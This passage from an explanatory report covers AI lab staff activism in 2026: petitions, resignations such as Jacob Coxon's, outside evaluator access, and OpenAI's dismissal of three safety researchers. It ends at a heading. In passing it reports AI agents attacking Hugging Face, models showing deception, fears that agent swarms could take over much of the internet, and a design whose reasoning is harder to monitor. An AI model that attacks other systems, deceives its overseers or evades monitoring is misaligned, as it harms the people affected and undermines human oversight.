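Several differences from 2018 help explain why the petition failed. About 600 of Google's nearly 195,000 employees signed the petition, or 0.3%, compared with nearly 5% during the Maven protest. Refusing the work would have meant leaving it to OpenAI and risking the treatment Anthropic had received. Google had also removed the principles that staff could once accuse it of breaking. According to Turner, senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign the agreement, which would have given worried colleagues less reason to organise in time.

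### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest letter by lab staff on AI risk appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Its signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They said society might need more time, but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

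*Pacing the Frontier* asked only that the US government support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These tools might include ways to verify that a lab or a country had slowed down. The letter did not specify any tools, set a deadline or ask a lab to change its plans. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called its language "notably careful and slightly vague".

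The organisers had collected most of the names before the public saw the text. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employees accounted for 533, OpenAI's for 330, Google's for 191 and Meta's for 62. The total passed 1,200 the next day and had reached 1,324 by early August, when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. About 86% of the 1,324 had signed by the end of launch day, and few of them had to wonder whether anyone else would sign.

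The number of OpenAI signatories later rose to 394, according to an October letter by three researchers the company had dismissed (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). That was about 3.8% of its staff, if LinkedIn's July count of 10,473 employees was roughly right. Andrew Trask used LinkedIn figures from the first evening to estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's, and 1.9% of the Google group he counted (Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). These shares don't measure how many employees agreed with the petition. Anthropic's chief executive had signed by that evening, but many of the employees who hadn't may not have heard about it yet. The staff totals also include sales and support staff, so the share among researchers was probably higher.

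The signatories' seniority was more unusual than their number. They included three scientists who set research direction at their labs, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Shengjia Zhao of Meta. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain, also signed. The founders who signed included Dario Amodei, Jack Clark, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah of Anthropic, and Wojciech Zaremba, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at its foundation. Google DeepMind's most senior signatories included Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment, and Jasjeet Sekhon, its chief strategy officer. Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

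The wording helped bring these people together. Jasmine Wang, one of the three dismissed researchers, had coined the term "pacing" at OpenAI, according to their letter. The word is milder than "pause" and does not specify how much anyone would slow down. Mowshowitz also credited the organisers with avoiding any explicit statement that AI might kill everyone, and with separating preparation for a slowdown from a demand to begin one, which let people sign whether or not they thought it was time to slow down.

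In their comments, the signatories disagreed about whether AI development should slow down or stop. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the labs must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, was "not in favor of stopping".

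Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, welcomed the petition but thought it understated the danger. The phrase "address emerging risks", for example, could refer to agents that break into other companies or to machines that wipe out humanity. He would have written that society may need the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred that sentence, but believed the word "stop" would have driven away many signatories. The organisers appear to have accepted less clear wording to attract senior signatories. That made some sense if they mainly wanted to show officials in Washington that the industry's leading scientists were worried, but the petition gave those officials no policy to adopt.

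### What company support shows

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition. Anthropic wrote that its research pointed to the need for tools to pace development. OpenAI was more cautious, writing that AI progress might at some point be so fast that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google did not endorse the petition and said only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

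Staff may have helped bring about these endorsements. OpenAI did not have to say publicly that the world might need to slow the company's main business, and its employees can now quote that statement to executives. Google's blander answer shows that a company could decline to endorse the petition even when some of its leaders had signed it.

There is stronger evidence that the two companies already agreed with the request. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Sam Altman and Hassabis had called for an international watchdog for advanced models. Altman also told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that helps write a request can remove anything it would find hard to accept. The published accounts do not show what, if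 anything, OpenAI changed.

The endorsements also did not require the companies to delay a model, share information or accept an inspector. If the government did create a system for slowing development, it would apply to their competitors as well. The support could still be sincere. The labs had a legal reason to ask the government to lead, because they feared that an agreement among themselves to slow down could break antitrust law, according to a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times. But Schulman had suggested that labs start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved, and neither endorsement included a commitment to do that.

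OpenAI shut down part of its research infrastructure on 20 July, eight days before the petition was published, so its pauses in training that summer are poor evidence of the petition's influence. The petition's language did spread. In September, Altman agreed with Amodei on the need to "pace the frontier" and told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. He did not offer to slow down alone, consistent with the petition's argument that no lab could risk doing so.

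The petition had less visible effect on the government it addressed. NDTV reported that President Trump dismissed the need for any slowdown and argued that American labs must stay ahead of China. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an accord on safety practices that six companies signed on 29 September. The accord consists of voluntary commitments by American companies, whereas the petition's signatories had asked for an international effort to make a coordinated slowdown possible.

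| Letter | Request | Signatories | Seniority | Company response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel one contract and never build technology for war | About 4,000 at Google | Dozens of senior engineers | Google published AI principles | Google let the contract lapse, but Maven continued and Google loosened its principles in 2025 |
| "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | Four protections for people who warn about risks | 13, six of them anonymous | Mostly former researchers | OpenAI pointed to existing channels | No lab publicly adopted all four |
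| Google's Pentagon petition, April 2026 | Refuse all classified work | More than 600 | More than 20 directors and vice-presidents | Google kept its stated opposition to some uses | Google signed the agreement within days |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US support for international tools to pace AI | 1,324 by early August | Chief scientists, founders and Anthropic's chief executive | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it | Executives adopted the language; Trump rejected a slowdown |

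### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

The Irish Times reported that by September some lab employees joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Executives learn less about their staff from each new letter if the same people keep signing, and the signatories usually have no organisation to follow up on the request. Some researchers therefore began to form groups that could outlast the news coverage.

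Former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to The Irish Times, the group began small and informal, and aimed to secure tougher protections and help staff jointly "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin addressed people wondering whether to resign as Coxon had, and urged those who stayed to think about "how to use your leverage in staying".

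Unlike a petition, a standing group could negotiate the details of a lab's promise, check whether the lab keeps it, and organise a response if the lab breaks it. Its members could also agree in advance on when they would refuse to work, although they would have to trust one another to act together. No membership figures, specific demands or concessions from a lab had become public by December 2026.

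## Resignations by researchers

Some researchers leave a lab because they think they can do more outside it than by arguing inside it, or because they no longer want to take part in its work. Most of the best-known departures since 2020 produced little visible change in the lab's plans within three months. The main exception is Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, although several other events that summer pushed the labs in the same direction.

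### How leaving puts pressure on a lab

When a researcher resigns, the lab loses their skills, which hurts most when few other people have them. But a lab with thousands of employees can usually replace one researcher, and executives have less reason to concede once that person has left. Threatening to resign can therefore be more powerful than resigning, which is why Turner wanted Google's chief scientist to threaten to resign over the Pentagon agreement.

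Leaving also shows that a person is serious. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can convey information that words cannot, provided that it requires a sacrifice that someone pretending would not make. Anyone at a lab can say that AI might kill everyone, and a cynic may suspect them of advertising the product's power. That suspicion is harder to maintain about someone who gives up a well-paid job and shares in the company. Sincere people can still be wrong, so such a resignation is better evidence of what a researcher believes than of how dangerous AI is.

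Researchers who have resigned can speak without considering the effect on their employer. Geoffrey Hinton gave this as his reason for leaving Google in 2023. Confidentiality agreements usually still apply, so a former employee may be free to give an opinion but not the evidence for it.

The drawback of resigning is that the lab loses a dissenter. Suppose that 10 of the 40 researchers on a team would argue for delaying a model. If six of them resign and the lab replaces them with people who would not, the share who favor delay falls from 25% to 10%, and executives will find the next argument easier to win. Those who leave also lose access to internal test results, so they soon know less about the newest models than their former colleagues.

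### The main departures

Some of these people left mainly over safety, while others had mixed or different reasons.

| Who left | Role | Over safety? | Stated reason | Request | Result within about three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders, from OpenAI, around the end of 2020 | Dario Amodei, vice president of research, and several colleagues | Largely | Doubts about how seriously OpenAI took the risks | None in public | They founded Anthropic; OpenAI announced no change |
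| Jan Leike, from OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-leader of the Superalignment team | Yes | Safety had lost out to products | More work on safety, security and monitoring | OpenAI dissolved his team and created a board safety committee |
| Jacob Coxon, from Anthropic, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher | Yes | A race towards self-improving superintelligence | Agreements to pace development; staff to demand different conditions | Promises of outside evaluators and a training delay, with other likely causes |
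| Geoffrey Hinton, from Google, May 2023 | Senior researcher | Partly | Freedom to discuss AI's dangers; he was also 75 | No further scaling until developers know whether they can control AI | Wide publicity; Google continued to expand its chatbot |
| Mrinank Sharma, from Anthropic, February 2026 | Leader of the Safeguards Research Team | Partly | A world "in peril" and a wish to study poetry | Nothing specific | No known concession |
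| Ilya Sutskever, from OpenAI, May 2024 | Chief scientist | Not stated | A personally meaningful project | None in public | He founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Zoë Hitzig, from OpenAI, February 2026 | Researcher | No | Advertising in ChatGPT | Other ways to pay for free access | No announced change |

Amodei has explained his group's departure from OpenAI in several interviews, including the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said the founders were not convinced that OpenAI was serious enough about getting the technology right, and he thought building a company around their own vision would be more productive than arguing against someone else's.

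Leike publicly criticised OpenAI when he left and Sutskever did not, though people often treat them as having left in protest together because they announced their departures within hours of each other. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. He may have had doubts he didn't state, since he had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier, but he made no public demand. Eleven days after Leike's criticism, OpenAI announced a new safety committee of its board, with Altman among its first members. In the same announcement, it said it had begun training its next frontier model. Leike joined Anthropic that month, so he gave up less by leaving OpenAI than he would have by leaving frontier research.

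Hitzig and Sharma also raised different concerns when they resigned in February 2026, although *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) presented that week's resignations as warnings from researchers who built safety guardrails. Hitzig objected to advertising and resigned on the day OpenAI began testing it in ChatGPT. Sharma did lead a safety team, but his letter discussed several global crises at once and made no specific demand of Anthropic. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* described the letter, which had footnotes, as one of the strangest of its kind. Two weeks after he resigned, Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause, though nothing links that decision to his departure.

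### Jacob Coxon's complaint

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of his Wall Street Journal interview, he had moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for taking safety seriously. He found its efforts sincere but came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

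When he announced his resignation on X on 8 September, he therefore criticised the race more than the people in it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stressed that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. At Anthropic, he wrote, staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would act as responsibly (Nolan, 2026, in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

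Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which translated much of his thread into Turkish, reported that he thought incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American labs to agree to pace development, but that preventing a global race might require a greater sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He asked researchers at the labs whether they wanted to start a superintelligent RL run without a rigorous understanding of the model's mind, and whether they should use the moment to demand different conditions.

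Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He was also leaving the industry, so he could not expect a rival lab to make up the loss. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). His post had more than 115 million views by then.

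### Why a junior researcher had so much effect

Sharma had been more senior than Coxon at the same company, but his resignation seven months earlier had led to no visible change. Coxon made a clearer accusation, in a week when people were already talking about the danger. OpenAI had released Astra five days earlier, and Pachocki had published his warning on the Sunday. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of mathematics' most famous unsolved problems, as Axios reported.

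Coxon also had public support from colleagues who knew more about alignment than he did. Hubinger, the head of alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right about what staff believed. Samuel Marks, who led the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Posting in a personal capacity, Marks said that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour (Nolan). Without this support, Anthropic could have described Coxon as a pretraining specialist who did not understand its safety work.

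Hubinger and Marks spoke bluntly without resigning, which weakens the argument that only former employees can. But they spoke after Coxon had drawn the attention and taken the largest personal risk. Inside Anthropic, one employee wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public", according to The Irish Times. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind also voiced their fears publicly that week. Six people told the newspaper that AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards.

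Coxon had not expected to slow the race by himself. He saw his departure as a way to add one more insider's voice, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. In the days that followed, his departure made it easier for people who had stayed to speak up.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not propose halting training.

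Amodei had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense. He argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little about alignment from the extra time. He compared studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do show faults such as deception and are capable enough to study, so he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

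Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier lab would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the lab followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess both how it trained models and the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

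Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. Demis Hassabis supported the proposal, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not address Coxon's main fear, which was what AI might do inside a lab as it improved itself.

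### How much Coxon changed

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his position, and Coxon's resignation was not one of them. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development over the summer, and the second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. His essay links to METR's investigation of the attack and to Pachocki's "An Alien Mind", so both evidently informed his argument.

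The ideas were also older than the resignation. Amodei had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June that governments should be able to intervene when a model presented significant risks, and he had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July. Altman said pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions we've had at OpenAI in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Even without Coxon, Amodei might well have published something similar that autumn.

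The timing still suggests that Coxon had some effect. Anthropic's staff were publicly agreeing that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and executives at several labs were hearing demands for a pause. Coxon had accused the company of understanding the risks and racing anyway. A commitment that Anthropic would keep regardless of what its rivals did at least partly answered that accusation, which a general statement of concern would not have done. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto also thought that Coxon had helped make safety a mainstream concern and so made people more receptive to the essay. Coxon probably had more influence on when Amodei spoke, and perhaps on how much Amodei promised, than on what Amodei believed.

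### What happened to the evaluator promises

Until recently, outside testers often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing this late could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a lab's monitoring and procedures, which a tester cannot examine by questioning a finished model.

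Anthropic delivered most of what it had promised within five weeks. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architectures. Anthropic could require narrow redactions but could not veto METR's findings. METR could publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

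The terms could have been more restrictive. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic's other evaluators had weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needed the company's approval to publish. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the lab they assess, but it still chose the evaluators itself.

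After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR also published an estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself accounted for much of the increase (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Outsiders could not have worked this out alone. This is evidence that the arrangement works, since Anthropic had just called for the industry to slow down and had little to gain from the finding.

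OpenAI took longer and delivered less, as its agreements of 16 November with four organisations covered only short pilot projects. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that their access was "nothing like employee level". The evaluators could not use OpenAI's internal Slack, and the company limited whom they could talk to. METR's assessment was narrower than it had proposed. Transluce had six weeks and could not publish results about models that OpenAI used only internally. None of the four projects checked whether OpenAI followed its own safety practices, which was the first job Amodei had given to embedded evaluators.

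OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of September. Mikita Balesni recalled that evaluators were still negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise. OpenAI had dismissed Balesni, so he had reason to be critical, but the published scope of the projects supports his account. OpenAI could still widen access after the pilots.

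Neither arrangement gives the evaluators any power to stop a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if findings carried little weight in decisions. Coxon had not asked for evaluators. The labs gave their critics an easier way to verify restraint, but an agreement to slow down remained a proposal.

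### Anthropic delays a training run

Anthropic came closer to Coxon's request on 30 November, 12 weeks after he left. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for a law to limit how fast AI could contribute to its own development. Anthropic had also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with them by then.

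The company had meanwhile begun to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable successors, although safety work was exempt. Amodei wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were moving. Smaller research projects continued during the delay.

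Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check either the original date or the new one. Anthropic had disclosed the delay to investors a month earlier, saying it had put off pretraining for more than a month to protect the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) from theft. The delay was probably real, since misleading investors carries legal risk. But the explanation given to investors makes it harder to attribute the delay to Coxon, whose warning was about losing control of AI. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay, and no public account connects it to the resignation.

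### The accusation that it was staged

Some observers suspected that Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay were part of an orchestrated campaign, or that the essay was marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, had accused the company in October 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that protect it from competitors.

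Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic arranged the resignation. Coxon said he gave up his shares, and he called the company irresponsible while it was preparing to sell stock. An alignment leader then told potential investors, in effect, that Anthropic had no plan for controlling the technology it hoped to build. This would be a very risky way to advertise, even though a company might like its products to sound powerful. Hubinger's and Marks's statements also matched concerns that researchers at several labs had been raising privately for months.

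A company can use a researcher's resignation to pursue regulatory capture even if the resignation is sincere rather than staged. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argued that rules written for labs with large legal teams would let those labs shut out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei had spent pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). His second point is stronger, because rules that apply only to frontier labs would not affect most start-ups until they train frontier models themselves, whereas a regulator with the power to stop a lab could abuse that power or use it to favour a competitor.

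Anthropic's lobbying gave critics a better reason for suspicion. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, described a draft federal bill that the company had quietly circulated. Under the bill, the government could halt training only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single court in Washington that the danger was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. Any order would expire after 45 days. The bill would also have stopped states from requiring labs to publish safety plans or admit independent evaluators. Wiblin accepted that Anthropic had reason to fear giving wide powers to an administration that had been hostile to it, but he thought the bill would mostly let the company decide when to stop training.

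In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards and that states should be free to go further in most areas. This position is hard to reconcile with the draft and suggests that criticism had some effect on Anthropic. It doesn't show whether the company's earlier position came from self-interest, distrust of the government or a badly written bill.

### Staying or leaving

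Wiblin thinks staff should object loudly and "sometimes" quit and speak publicly. He argues that this has worked well for the modest effort involved, partly because many people at the labs want to do the right thing. The labs also fear that employees will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need.

Amodei has described a similar pressure in recruitment. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This supports Wiblin's claim, though Amodei's account makes his own company look good. Mowshowitz noted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may also exaggerate how much they care about a practice to seem a good fit.

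Leaving to found a new lab can also speed up the race. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI over safety and built its strongest competitor, and Sutskever also founded a company to develop superintelligence. Amodei says that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other labs' safety practices, but admits that it "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz is more critical, arguing that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that even its best practices are inadequate. Whether Anthropic's founders reduced the danger depends on what OpenAI would have done without a serious rival, which nobody can observe. Other labs adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published one in 2023, but by 2026 Coxon was describing a race with Anthropic as one of the two leaders.

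Hirschman had noticed a related problem with exit. If every firm in an industry has the same fault, dissatisfied customers may keep moving between them in search of a better one. Each firm then replaces some of the customers it loses, so none is under much pressure to improve. Coxon followed this pattern until September, when he left the industry. He had moved from one lab to a rival he thought more careful, then found a fault he believed no single company could fix.

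Researchers who stay can read unreleased results, object before a decision, and fill posts that might otherwise go to someone less worried. OpenAI's proposed dissent reports, for example, will be useful only if the employees who write them are willing to disagree. But Coxon warned against working on unquestioningly on the grounds that the work would happen anyway, and that excuse would justify staying through almost anything. Researchers can avoid relying on it by deciding in advance what would make them leave and telling a few colleagues, who can remind them later.

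Whether to resign also depends on the researcher's work. A pretraining researcher who thinks models are becoming too capable contributes to the danger by staying, so Coxon had less reason to remain than an alignment researcher would have. If Hubinger left, Anthropic would probably keep building stronger models, with one fewer experienced person trying to make them safe. He could still do more good by leaving if enough colleagues followed him or if his departure persuaded a government to act, but he would give up more useful work for that chance than a pretraining researcher would.

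## Dismissals, confidentiality rules and legal protection

A lab can dismiss researchers who stay and argue for caution, and it doesn't have to mention their arguments when it does. Most employees in California work "at will", meaning either side can end the job at any time for any reason the law doesn't forbid. In the best-known cases, the lab has cited mishandled information or other misconduct, and the employee has denied the accusation or called it a pretext.

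### Why safety work can look like a leak

Safety staff need outside help because no lab employs everyone who understands how models deceive their overseers. They also can't agree on limits for the whole industry without talking to people at other organisations.

Labs have good reasons to restrict those conversations. If a new design cuts the cost of a $1 billion training run by a fifth, a competitor that learns of it saves $200 million, and one sentence might reveal the design. Spying is also a realistic threat. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentioned the recent arrest of a Saudi national accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms.

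The same message can inform an outside expert and reveal a company secret. Suppose a researcher wants labs to agree on how many times a model may loop through its layers before it produces any text. An outside expert can't judge whether a proposed limit is sensible without knowing roughly what the labs are building, and that information may be confidential. If the researcher leaves it out to protect the company, the expert has little to assess.

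Anthropic has listed what its staff may not share with METR's evaluators, according to The Wall Street Journal. The list makes the limits clear to staff, but it bans sharing architectures, so the evaluators lack information they would need to judge a design like Astra's.

### The leak inquiry at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been investigating why Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor, and was the company's technical contact for METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni worked on alignment tests and on an agreement between companies to keep models monitorable. Wang co-led the programme that developed OpenAI's safety cases.

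The inquiry followed The Information's 1 September article about Astra's design. Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff the company was looking for the source, and its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, denies leaking anything confidential to The Information.

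Korbak had a work reason to talk to Greenblatt, because METR had hired him as a contractor to help analyse the records of the attack. Korbak said they communicated through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal. The security officers found that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. California generally bars employers from demanding access to private messages except when investigating misconduct, so OpenAI may have been entitled to ask for them.

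About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard took his badge, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He said nobody gave him details or put anything in writing.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public response |
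|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, including through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing | Staff did not have approval to use Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets first | The violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
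| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email by mistake | The access itself was not the problem |

On 8 October the three published a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied being The Information's source and said its article had damaged their efforts to negotiate limits on unmonitorable designs. They also mentioned a rumour about a memo to the board, which OpenAI had never raised with them.

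Korbak and colleagues made three requests:

1. OpenAI should keep Sam Altman's promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access.
2. It should not adopt anything that makes frontier models harder to monitor while it still relies on monitoring for safety.
3. It should publicly support open discussion with outside safety researchers, and write clear rules for how staff may work with them.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that they had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. In their statement, carried by Financial Express, they said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. The company gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's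 commitment to safety*.

### What neither side has published

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rule each person broke. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the company described a "pattern of misconduct" but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face inquiry. This conflicts with what Korbak says OpenAI told him. The company may have had a different reason that it chose not to give at the meeting, or the manager may have explained the reason badly.

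The researchers have not published their chats with Greenblatt, the version of the proposal that Balesni sent him, or the permission Balesni says he had. Some of the messages may no longer exist. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that disappearing messages are normal security practice in Silicon Valley. That is a reasonable defence, since deleting old messages limits what someone can learn from a stolen phone. But neither the researchers nor OpenAI can use any deleted messages to prove their case. A company facing government inquiries also normally has to preserve relevant records, though OpenAI has not said that this was its objection.

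Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak thinks his warnings about monitorability were the cause. OpenAI gave no written explanation, which supports their suspicion. So does its statement that it had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox, since she says that was the only subject it raised with her.

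On the other hand, OpenAI had employed all three to work on safety and let them argue with senior staff. It put Korbak on the METR collaboration team even though he had complained internally that METR might not get enough access. That makes it less likely that the company simply wanted to silence him.

OpenAI may instead have started to enforce confidentiality more strictly after a damaging leak, and applied the new standard to conduct it had tolerated in the summer. The three researchers complain partly that the rules changed without warning. After The Wall Street Journal published its account, Balesni wrote that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A change in enforcement would explain why both sides seem sure they behaved properly. It would still discourage other researchers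 from talking to outsiders, because they couldn't tell which of their habits might get them fired.

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has a stake in the dispute, and frightened employees are unlikely to confirm his account publicly. Wang worried that staff would be too afraid to tell auditors what was happening. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI's control over which employees some of the assessors speak to, and that control could make the problem worse.

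Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information.

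The lawmakers cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had not mentioned those warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August. The new letter set a deadline of 13 November, but a letter from members of the minority party can't compel an answer, and none from OpenAI has become public.

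### Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ryan Beiermeister

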